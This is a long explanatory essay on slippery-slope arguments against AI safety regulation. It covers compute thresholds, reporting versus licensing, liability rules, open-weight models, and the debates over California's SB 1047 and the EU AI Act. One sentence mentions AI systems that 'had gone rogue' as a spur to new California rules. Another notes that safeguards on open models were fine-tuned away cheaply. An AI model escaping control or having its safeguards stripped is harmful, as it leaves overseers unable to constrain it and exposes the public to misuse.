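# Slippery-slope arguments against AI safety regulation

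## The two claims and the rules they concern

People who make a slippery-slope argument against AI safety regulation say lawmakers should reject a modest rule because adopting it will make a much harsher one more likely. Two versions recur in debates over AI law. The first is that compute thresholds lead to licensing: once the law singles out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, government will end up deciding who may write and release software. The second is that liability rules lead to bans on open models: once developers are liable in court for harm their models cause, publishing a model that anyone can download will become impossible.

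Both claims have the same form, so the same terms can describe them. The *first step* is the measure now proposed, and the *feared step* is the later measure that the speaker warns about. A *slope claim* is the claim that adopting the first step makes the feared step more likely.

Much of the argument has been about two pieces of legislation, California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A milder law, SB 53, followed in 2025. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, began to apply in August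 2025, and most of the rest a year later. Amendments that won final approval in June 2026 pushed back some deadlines (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Act will now take full effect in August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### Logical and causal slopes

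In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh deliberately defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. His running example is gun registration. With a registry, the police know which houses to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper and therefore easier to vote for.

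That is a causal argument. A logical slippery-slope argument concerns what accepting A commits you to, whatever anyone later does. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson describes two variants in *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014). In one, A and B do not differ in any way that matters, so whoever accepts A has to accept B. Applied to AI, the argument would be that any model dangerous enough that the government should be told about it is dangerous enough to require government approval. Jefferson notes that this sort of argument works equally well in reverse. A supporter of licensing could accept the same premise and conclude that licences are fine.

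The other variant proceeds by tiny steps. If a model that took 10^26 operations to train should be regulated, so should a model that took one operation fewer, and so on down to a program on a laptop. This reasoning gives some force to complaints that a compute threshold is arbitrary. But philosophers widely agree that this form of argument is invalid, and Jefferson repeats a standard example to show why. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but nobody concludes from this that driving at 10 is no different from driving at 100.

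The AI debate concerns the causal version, since opponents of regulation are predicting what legislatures, agencies and courts will do. Volokh argues that in law generally, a principled line may fail to hold because other voters, judges and legislators may not choose to stop there. A line with no principled basis can also hold, as speed limits show. The logical version still affects the causal one, because people who see two measures as similar may move from one to the other even if they are mistaken.

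A causal claim is a comparison between two futures, and it is easy to lose track of one of them. What the slope adds to the cost of the first step is roughly

(chance of the feared step with the first step − chance of it without) × how bad the feared step would be.

Suppose licensing has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years if lawmakers adopt a compute threshold, and a 25% chance if they don't. The threshold then raises the chance of licensing by five percentage points. An opponent who attributes the full 30% to the threshold is including the 25% chance that existed without it. Adopting one rule can also make a later rule less likely. In *Slippery Slope June*, a 2022 restatement on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh acknowledges that gun registration might energize gun-rights groups and so make confiscation less likely.

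California offers a reason to take the second future seriously. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and two years later, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue, ordered state agencies to draw up safety plans that revived parts of it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Tougher rules came back onto the agenda although the bill that was supposed to start the slide had died. (The state had enacted SB 53 in the meantime, so this doesn't rule a slope out.)

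In the textbook form of the slippery-slope argument, as the philosopher Hugh LaFollette sets it out in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the speaker grants that the first step would be acceptable if things stopped there. Real opponents often think the threshold or the liability rule is harmful in itself, and add the slippery-slope argument for listeners who don't. A *first-step objection* is the complaint that the proposed measure is itself harmful, whatever follows it. It may well be right, but it needs different evidence from the slippery-slope argument, and Jefferson thinks intellectual honesty requires stating it separately.

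### Training compute and why laws count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training uses data to adjust them. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is a total amount of computation, but ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described it as a speed, 10^26 operations per second. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

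The numbers mean little without a machine to attach them to. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at its rated speed for a week. That makes about 10^22 in a year, so:

- 10^23 FLOP is ten of these chips running for a year.
- 10^25 FLOP is a thousand chips for a year. The EU AI Act has its line for the riskiest general-purpose models here.
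- 10^26 FLOP is ten thousand chips for a year. This is the line in California and New York, as Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining frontier model*.

Chips in real training runs fall short of their rated speed, so the true counts are higher, though newer chips do more computation per year, which lowers them. Either way, a threshold at 10^23 would cover projects a thousand times smaller than a threshold at 10^26 would.

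Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for danger because nobody can directly measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet. This works because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes on data it has not seen. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, though abilities improve less smoothly than errors fall. Small versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

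Compute is also a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a separate exemption. SB 1047 would have covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to build.

Still, training compute is a crude stand-in. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, which is enough for a model below a threshold to match models above it. They conclude that a threshold should be a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and generally should not determine what a developer must then do. The Institute for Law & AI largely agrees.

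Training compute has also been getting worse as a proxy. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Other leading models may use far more compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the frontier at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

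Someone watching for a slippery slope can't tell from a change in the threshold alone whether a rule has become stricter. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, and anyone who expected thresholds to creep downward will see this as the start. But if algorithms improve and the threshold stays fixed, increasingly capable models fall below it, so lowering it might only keep the rule as strict as it was. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold, for instance if models above it turn out to be harmless.

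### Reporting duties and licences

A reporting duty and a licensing requirement can apply to the same models and involve the same paperwork, but they differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a reporting duty, the developer tells the authorities what it is doing and carries on. Under a licensing requirement, the developer may not develop, release or export the model until an official approves. An official who dislikes a model must find legal grounds and act to stop it under a reporting duty, but can block it under a licensing requirement simply by leaving the application undecided.

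The first compute threshold imposed reporting duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to notify the government when they developed a model above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. Under the EU AI Act, developers above the threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks, but their basic duty toward the Commission is to notify it. California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York and Illinois have comparable laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

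Many possible rules fall between the two. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended state safety standards, compulsory outside testing at every stage, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Such a regime amounts to licensing if a company may not release its model until it has passed the tests. Sometimes developers wait for government approval before release even though the law doesn't require it, an arrangement known as *de facto licensing*.

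The word "software" in the slope claim is also ambiguous. The feared step could be requiring permission for a dozen giant models or for computer programs in general. The narrow requirement is much easier to imagine and much less alarming, and evidence that it is coming is not yet evidence that the broad one is.

### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the model's developer. The liability rule determines what the hospital has to prove.

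Under *negligence*, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The court will ask whether the developer tested for this kind of misuse, what it did with the results, and whether the harm was foreseeable. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that training compute could serve as an indicator of foreseeability, which would make it harder for the developer of a very large model to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

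Under *strict liability*, the developer has to pay if the hospital shows that the model caused a kind of harm the rule covers, even if the developer did everything right. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives.

The claim that liability leads to bans is much more plausible for strict liability than for negligence. A careful developer can release a model under a negligence rule and expect to win in court, whereas under strict liability, care only reduces how often it pays damages. The difference is smaller in practice, because no one knows what a court will consider reasonable care for a technology this new, and a developer who can't predict that may behave as if the rule were strict.

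### Open-weight models and the two meanings of "ban"

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, even though the developer may keep the training data and code private.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can see what customers ask for, cut off an abuser, repair a flaw, or switch the model off. A company that publishes the weights loses these abilities, because it can't monitor or control the copies on other people's machines. Users can also train their copies further, which is known as fine-tuning, and can use this to remove the safeguards. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run. Lawmakers then have to decide whose model the altered copy is. Under SB 1047, a copy fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted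 as a new model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original.

For liability, this means that a developer can keep reducing a closed model's risk after release but must address all of an open model's risks beforehand.

A *legal ban* on open models is a law that forbids publishing the weights. A *practical ban* leaves publication lawful but makes it so costly that nobody does it. A developer will publish if its gain exceeds the expected damages plus the cost of compliance. Suppose a release is worth $20 million to the developer, compliance costs $5 million, and there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment. The expected cost is $15 million, so the developer publishes. If the chance of the judgment rises to 2%, the expected cost is $25 million and the developer withholds the model. Open models are vulnerable to this because much of their value goes to the people who download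 them, and the developer weighs only its own share.

Much of the dispute over the second slope claim arises because people mean different things by "ban." One person may check the statutes for a prohibition while another counts the models that developers stopped publishing, and they can reach different conclusions about the same law and both be right. Some duties fall between the two meanings. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, no open-weight model could comply, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

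A rule can also be a practical ban for some companies and not others, since a cost that a large company can absorb may put a small one out of business. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this argument against the 10^25 threshold in November 2026, saying that the expense would reach small developers and favour the large laboratories.

The argument that a liability rule would stop developers from publishing model weights is often an objection to the rule itself. If the rule alone would have that effect, the harm comes from the first step, and the right response is to argue about the size of the damages or the standard of care. The argument becomes a slippery-slope claim only when the speaker adds that the rule, tolerable as written, will make a later, harsher rule more likely.

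## What opponents said in California and Brussels

Most of what opponents said about SB 1047 and the EU AI Act was criticism of the rules themselves, which by that definition is not a slippery-slope argument. They said that the duties were vague, that the costs would fall on small developers, or that nobody could safely publish an open model. Some also predicted what officials or lawmakers would do next, and a few based their argument on such a prediction. Hardly anyone set out the whole path from a compute threshold to licensing, or from liability to a ban, so a reader has to piece the full claims together from several speakers.

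### Licensing proposals in 2023

The fear of licensing had a solid basis, since prominent people had publicly asked for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of compute, though he would have preferred one based on what models can do. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) recalls that many people were suspicious of a leading company that asked for regulation.

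Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, which called industry self-regulation an important first step but said governments would have to go further.

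In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a federal law that included both measures at issue, licensing and liability. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and people harmed by AI could sue.

Someone who read all this in 2023 could reasonably suspect that a reporting threshold was a step towards licensing. Anderljung and colleagues treated reporting and licensing as parts of one toolkit, and gave 10^26 operations as an example of where a legal definition might begin. President Biden's order used the same number that October as a threshold for reporting, but did not require a licence.

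But the proposals also make the slippery-slope claim harder to establish. All of them came before any American compute threshold existed, so licensing already had some chance of being adopted without one. Opponents of licensing also didn't need a slippery-slope argument at this stage. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, attacked the proposals directly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in a few hands.

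### Andreessen and Togelius

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He was writing about censorship, and feared that a framework for restricting terrible content, such as hate speech, would lead to the suppression of whatever speech officials and activists dislike. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, also reported the remark as being about censorship. Quoting it as a prediction about compute thresholds or liability misuses it.

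Andreessen's slippery-slope argument about speech is well formed. He explains how the slide would happen, with government agencies and pressure groups pushing to extend a framework once it exists, and he offers a decade of social media as evidence. He also grants that every platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. This concession is honest but limits the argument's use, because the risk of further restrictions is no reason to refuse a first step that always happens. He allows for exceptions to the slide and praised one of them, Twitter, which had rolled back many of its moderation decisions under Elon Musk.

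Andreessen's essay makes a different argument about safety rules, based on the idea of "Baptists and Bootleggers." Sincere reformers (the Baptists) make the moral case for a law, and companies that profit from it (the Bootleggers) shape what it does. He expected AI regulation to produce a cartel of "government-blessed" vendors, protected from startups and open-source competitors. If the companies shape the first law, this is an objection to that law itself. It would be a slippery-slope argument if they used a mild law to get a harsher one later. Andreessen's example, the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, is a single law that he thinks the big banks captured.

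Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, came closest to the fear about software in general, calling regulation of the underlying technology "not so much a slippery slope as an abyss." In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, Togelius (2023) argues that modern AI consists largely of matrix multiplication, which any computer can do, and that researchers have repeatedly reached the same capability by different methods. If a law restricts models above a certain number of parameters, they might use many smaller models that communicate, or store what the model knows in some other format. He concludes that an effective rule would have to cover personal computing, with some authority watching what people run on their own devices and an ever-changing definition of what is forbidden.

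He was right to reject the label. He claims that effective regulation requires surveillance, which doesn't imply that lawmakers who pass an ineffective rule will later pass an effective one. They might instead keep the ineffective rule for decades. His argument would be a slippery-slope argument only if it also claimed that lawmakers will respond to evasion by widening the law, which is plausible but needs evidence.

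His premise was also weak for the largest models, because nobody can hide a training run of 10^26 operations in a bedroom. However, better algorithms will reduce the computation needed to train a risky model.

### Brussels, 2022 and 2023

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The Council, where national governments negotiate, added some in 2022, and the European Parliament wrote its own version in 2023. Opponents mostly objected to the current draft rather than predicting further expansion, even though the text's scope was growing as they wrote.

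In August 2022 Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* that the Council's text would expose developers of open general-purpose models to legal liability and so discourage them from publishing. In April 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that releases open datasets for training AI, sent the Parliament an open letter. It warned that open release in Europe could become impossible if developers had to monitor or control what other people did with their models. Both Engler and LAION thought the draft itself would create a practical ban on open release.

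That July, GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models for other developers, joined LAION, Creative Commons and others in a paper called *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked for changes to the Act so that putting a component in a public repository would not by itself bring a developer under it, the research exemption would allow some testing in realistic conditions, and the duties for foundation models (large models on which others build products) would be proportionate. They broadly accepted the law, and their requests were a first-step objection in its mildest form.

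In an open letter in June 2023, more than 150 executives warned that the Act would bring high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, and predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped organise the letter and advised the new Paris company Mistral, also warned that the Act as drafted could kill Mistral. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in November that the law should regulate applications and not models. He said that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though someone might use it to write malware.

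These opponents predicted how companies and investors would respond to the rule. None of them based their case on the prospect of a later, harsher law.

A joint paper by France, Germany and Italy supported Mensch's position that same month. The three governments wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first. If developers broke the codes, a system of penalties could follow after a period of observation. This was the clearest sequence of steps in the European debate, and it came from governments that wanted lighter rules and offered the later penalties as a reassurance.

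The European dispute soon became evidence in California. a16z (2024), in a letter to Senator Wiener, warned that developers might avoid the state, since Apple and Meta had announced that they would hold AI products back from the EU because of its regulations. (The article that the firm cited on Apple concerned a different EU law, on large technology companies.)

### California and the threshold

That letter, which a16z's chief legal officer signed on August 2, 2024, also contains the closest thing to a true slope claim about thresholds. SB 1047 would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division, which could have changed the definition of a covered model from 2027. According to a16z, the bill gave "no guarantee that it will constrain its own authority," and there was a significant risk that startups would increasingly come under the Division's jurisdiction. Like a true slope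 claim, this argument identifies who would make the later decision and why the first step would make it easier. However, a16z was warning about wider coverage and did not predict licensing in the letter.

Other parts of the letter resemble slippery-slope arguments but object to the reach of the bill itself. The firm wrote that the bill applied to startups through an "arbitrary and shifting threshold," and that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within the year because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. That increase would require no further decision by officials, so it would follow from the bill as written.

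The firm also counted existing models using a threshold that didn't apply to them. It found at least three above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The bill applied that figure to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, but these were original models.

a16z also cited a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" based on processing speed. The same limits would catch today's smartphones. The example illustrates well how fixed thresholds become outdated, but it partly conflicts with the complaint about the Division, because someone has to be able to update them. A law could meet both complaints by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it, and a16z did object that the bill put no guardrails on the process.

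Both sides were describing the same clause. "They could move the threshold up or down," Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, told Goldman. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) presented this power as a virtue because the law could adapt as the science improved. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) noted that regulators could raise the thresholds if they became a problem. The two sides disagreed about which way officials would move the threshold, and only a16z offered evidence on that question, citing export controls.

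In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, said that if California passed the bill it would "set a precedent for other states," with a national battle to follow. This is another kind of slippery-slope claim, about the law spreading to other states. It would be just as true of a good law, so it adds to the case against SB 1047 only for someone who already thinks the bill is harmful or expects the copies to be stricter.

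Midha also argued that as algorithms became more efficient, models using far less than 10^26 operations would match the best current ones, and that the threshold would therefore expand to cover many more models. In fact, better algorithms would let more capable models stay below a fixed threshold. The interviewer then claimed that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. This confuses speed with total computation, since a G4 running at about a billion operations a second would need roughly three billion years to reach 10^26.

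A coalition of organisations and individuals opposed to the bill expected cheaper computing to have the opposite effect. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, they complained that a company that trained a model above the threshold would face regulation "in perpetuity," while a competitor six months later might face none, because compute costs fall so fast. The bill had a $100 million cost floor, so cheaper computing would take a model of a given size out of its scope, and the coalition had the stronger argument. For a16z to be right, startups would have to keep spending more, and the firm did report that several it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models.

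The signatories also made one small slippery-slope claim, that the Division would have an incentive to investigate companies' finances to check that they were not secretly training covered models. The mechanism here is enforcement, since an agency responsible for a few large developers needs some way to find out whether other companies are training covered models.

Wiener replied that SB 1047 "does not require model developers to get permission or a license." That was correct, and it refutes the claim that the bill was itself a licensing scheme. It doesn't answer the slippery-slope argument, because someone who fears a licensing law in 2028 can agree that the 2024 bill isn't one.

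Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told Piper (2024) in an interview that some chief executives had suggested requiring licences and that he had turned the idea down. This was the step opponents feared, and they worried that his successors might take it.

Opponents could also have pointed to another passage in Wiener's letter. He wrote that the large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and that the bill would turn those promises into law because companies change their leaders and face competitive pressure. By his own account, SB 1047 was a step up from voluntary promises. The same reasoning could support a further step. If companies can't be trusted to keep voluntary promises, perhaps they can't be trusted to judge their own safety tests, and an official should approve the results. But that is a logical slope, and someone in the legislature would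 still have to want the next step.

### California and open models

The best-known line about open models comes from the coalition's letter. Its signatories granted that SB 1047 would ban no existing model but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier." Despite the word "gradual," this is a first-step objection rather than a slippery-slope argument, because it concerns the effects of a single law over time. The signatories expected new models to cross the threshold as the frontier moved up, and their developers to decide that publishing was too risky. The objection is serious if the liability is as heavy as the coalition believed.

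Most of the other well-known statements belong in the same category:

- Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors a personal submission. Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a web browser or a calculator, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm. If the law makes creators of such tools liable, he argued, in practice only big businesses with well-funded legal teams can create them.
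- Meta, whose Llama models were among the most widely used open models, argued that developers would be less likely to publish if they feared having to answer for everything others did with their code, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.
- Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made much the same point about liability for downstream use in a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).
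- Y Combinator, an investor in startups, organised an open letter against the bill, which Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported. It said that the testing and "kill switch" requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development."
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also focused on the kill switch, the duty to be able to shut a model down in an emergency, which in her view would kill open-source AI.

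Each of these people expected a practical ban, or something close to it, from the bill alone.

The objection to the kill switch depended largely on the bill's wording. Wiener replied that he had never meant the shutdown duty to reach models outside the developer's control and had amended the bill in June to make this clear. Brookings found that he was only partly right. The June amendment exempted derivatives outside the developer's control, and "derivatives" included unmodified copies, but it also applied the shutdown duty to "a covered model" without that exception. Li's reading therefore had some basis in the text when she made it, though the final version of the bill removed the ambiguity.

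Brookings criticized three other claims more strongly. Critics had said developers must "guarantee" or "prove" that a model was safe, but the bill at that point asked for reasonable assurance and explicitly did not require certainty. Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the jail risk came from perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. Several opponents, including Li and a16z, had written as if the bill's duties applied to small developers. The coalition also made the first mistake, so some of what looked like alarm about the future was a misreading of the bill's existing text.

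Brookings conceded that a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care, particularly since people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. To that extent the bill did make open release harder, but Brookings added that this matters only where ordinary negligence law doesn't already set a similar standard. Wiener relied on the same law when he told the investors that people could already sue any developer, large or small. Neither argument would reassure a developer who had never expected such a suit and now saw the state attorney general named in a statute.

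Two opponents also warned about what could follow once a law passed. Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research team, most clearly mixed such warnings with objections to the law itself. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he mostly complained that the requirements were ambiguous and that frightened developers would not release their best work. But he also described three ways in which things could get worse after the bill passed. The Division's five-person board could change the fine-tuning threshold, so that even small teams might need auditors. Interests hostile to open source could lobby that small board for costlier requirements. And a prosecutor might persuade a jury years later, when attitudes toward AI had changed, that precautions which had once seemed sensible were unreasonable.

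Ng's last point deserves more attention than it got. Under a standard such as reasonable care, the law can become stricter without a legislative vote because jurors come to expect more. SB 1047 would not have caused that change of mood, but it would have added another kind of lawsuit in which it could matter, alongside the negligence suits that were already possible.

The other slippery-slope claim about open models, near the end of a16z's letter, is the most carefully argued. The bill created an advisory committee to write guidelines on open-source AI and advise the legislature on future policy. a16z reasoned that because the bill already set minimum duties for every covered model, the committee could only add to the burden on open ones. The guidelines would not bind anyone, but courts often use official guidance to decide what is reasonable, so a developer who obeyed the statute and ignored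 the guidelines might still face a lawsuit from the attorney general. Wiener described the same committee as an advocate for open source.

That summer, legislators amended the bill to address some of its critics' objections. According to Brookings, the final version replaced the Division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," and it let the attorney general sue only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. These changes are some evidence against a one-way slide, at least while a bill is still in the legislature and its opponents are campaigning hard. They are weaker evidence about what happens after enactment, when most opponents have stopped campaigning.

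### The claim in 2026

Two years later, the claim had become largely an accusation about motives. On September 14, 2026, Rupar (2026) posted a remark by Vice President JD Vance, who found it strange that so many leading AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse." Two days later, the conservative site Townhall published *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, in which Bolt (2026) argued that the second target was open-source AI and warned of harm to competition and innovation.

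This is Andreessen's "Bootleggers" argument again, except that the companies now ask for regulation in public. A Trojan horse also differs from a slippery slope because the harm is already in the bill. If a bill hides a restriction on open models, the remedy is to read it closely.

华尔街见闻's *美国正一步步走向“封禁开源模型”？* (the title asks whether the United States is moving step by step towards a ban on open models) summarises a version of the argument from the All-In Podcast, an American technology show, that includes later steps. In this version, large AI companies push for a common safety standard, and regulators gradually write it into law. Open models can't meet requirements for monitoring, control and rollback, so they gradually lose their place in the market. An even-handed standard is enough to cause this, even if nobody wants a ban, provided lawmakers write it with closed models in mind. This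 version is the easiest of those in circulation to check, because one can examine whether an open-weight developer could comply with each new standard.

Opponents also continued to disagree about what counts as a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good. He was writing after the Trump administration had considered limiting open-weight models and most of the AI industry had signed a letter against the idea, organised by Nvidia. The administration cited national security and accused Chinese developers of copying American models, so the step opponents feared could come about without liability law.

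Some of those who had feared government control later faced it under President Trump. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed his deregulation agenda were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

### The chains written out

Most of the steps described below come from what opponents wrote, but some do not. For example, the step from safety standards to requiring permission comes from the people who proposed licensing in 2023. None of the California letters explains why lawmakers would take that step.

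From compute thresholds to licensing:

- First step: a law places reporting or testing duties on models above 10^26 operations.
- Middle steps: officials widen the definition of a covered model, as a16z feared, and other states copy the law, as Midha predicted. Regulators develop detailed safety standards. Lawmakers then require an official to confirm, before release, that a model meets them.
- Feared step: nobody may develop or release a large model without a licence, and in the broadest version the requirement spreads to other software.

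From rules on large models to surveillance of personal computing, completing the argument of Togelius:

- First step: a law restricts models of a certain type or size.
- Middle steps: developers reach the same capabilities by other methods, and lawmakers respond by widening the law when they could have tolerated the gap or repealed it.
- Feared step: an agency monitors what people compute on their own devices.

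From liability to a ban on open models:

- First step: developers must answer in court for harm that their models cause or enable.
- Middle steps: courts treat advisory guidelines for open models as the measure of reasonable care, as a16z warned. Juries come to expect more precautions, and lobbyists obtain costlier requirements, as Ng warned.
- Feared step: developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, whether or not any law forbids it.

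From common standards to the same result, in the podcast's version:

- First step: large companies and the government agree on one safety standard for all advanced models.
- Middle steps: legislators make the standard compulsory, including duties to monitor a model after release and to withdraw it.
- Feared step: open-weight developers cannot comply, and their models disappear from the lawful market.

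## What legal scholarship says makes one step lead to the next

Opponents in California and Brussels mostly didn't explain why anyone would take the next step in the chains they described. Volokh tries to explain this for law in general by listing *mechanisms*, the processes by which a first step changes the costs, beliefs, votes or powers that determine whether the feared step follows. The economists Rizzo and Whitman add several more in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*.

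Volokh begins with an imaginary world where slopes are rare. Voters there have time to study every bill, and their preferences are "single-peaked," meaning each voter has a favourite point on the range from no rule to the harshest rule and likes other points less the further they are from it. Suppose 30% want no police cameras on street corners, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. The middle group can vote with the third group to install the cameras and then with the first to keep face recognition out. In this world, if licensing is unpopular before a reporting law passes, it stays unpopular afterwards. Volokh's mechanisms are ways in which real voters, legislators and judges differ from the imaginary voters.

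### Lower costs and the need to enforce

A first step can make the next one cheaper. In another version of the camera example, 60% of the public would like full surveillance, with face recognition and archived tapes, 20% would accept only plain cameras, and 20% want none. In each of the first two groups, 30% think cameras cost too much. Full surveillance therefore gets 42% of the vote and fails, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. A few years later the cameras are in place and the objection about cost no longer applies, so full surveillance passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

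A reporting law for large AI models could do the same for licensing. The government would already have a legal definition of a covered model, a list of the companies that train them, and staff who can read a safety report. This is the most plausible mechanism for the first chain, but its strength depends on what the law creates. The early version of SB 1047 would have created a state office, whereas a law that only makes companies publish their safety practices would give a licensing scheme much less to use. A reporting law can also make licensing less likely, because voters who see an agency mishandle reports are unlikely to trust it with licences.

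Liability does much less to lower the cost of a ban. Lawsuits don't create an inspectorate that could enforce one, and the government doesn't need a register to find out who publishes open-weight models, since that information is already public online.

Another mechanism starts when people break or evade the first rule. Volokh imagines voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but who, once it is banned, prefer strict enforcement to a law that everyone ignores. In his example they are 20% of the public, enough to turn a mild ban into a harsh one. He admits that he missed a slide of this kind when he wrote an article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and sunglasses, and the obvious remedy is to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving.

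AI developers could evade a compute threshold by combining several smaller models, as Togelius predicted. Lawmakers who resent the evasion may lower the threshold or demand access to data-centre records. This reaction supplies the step missing from Togelius's argument about personal computing, although it leads more naturally to wider coverage and closer inspection than to licensing.

For open models, the same pressure leads more directly to the feared step. Suppose someone does serious harm with a downloaded model whose developer is bankrupt or out of reach abroad. The victim has nobody worth suing, and a legislature that wanted liability to work might decide it has to stop developers from publishing such models. But people can also give up on a law that is widely broken. Volokh notes that flagrant violations of Prohibition led many Americans to favour its repeal.

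### Equal treatment and administrative burden

Some people dislike a halfway rule because it treats similar cases differently. Volokh's example is a school voucher that parents can spend at secular private schools but not religious ones. A voter who opposes all vouchers may still think it unfair to exclude religious schools, and so vote to extend the programme to them.

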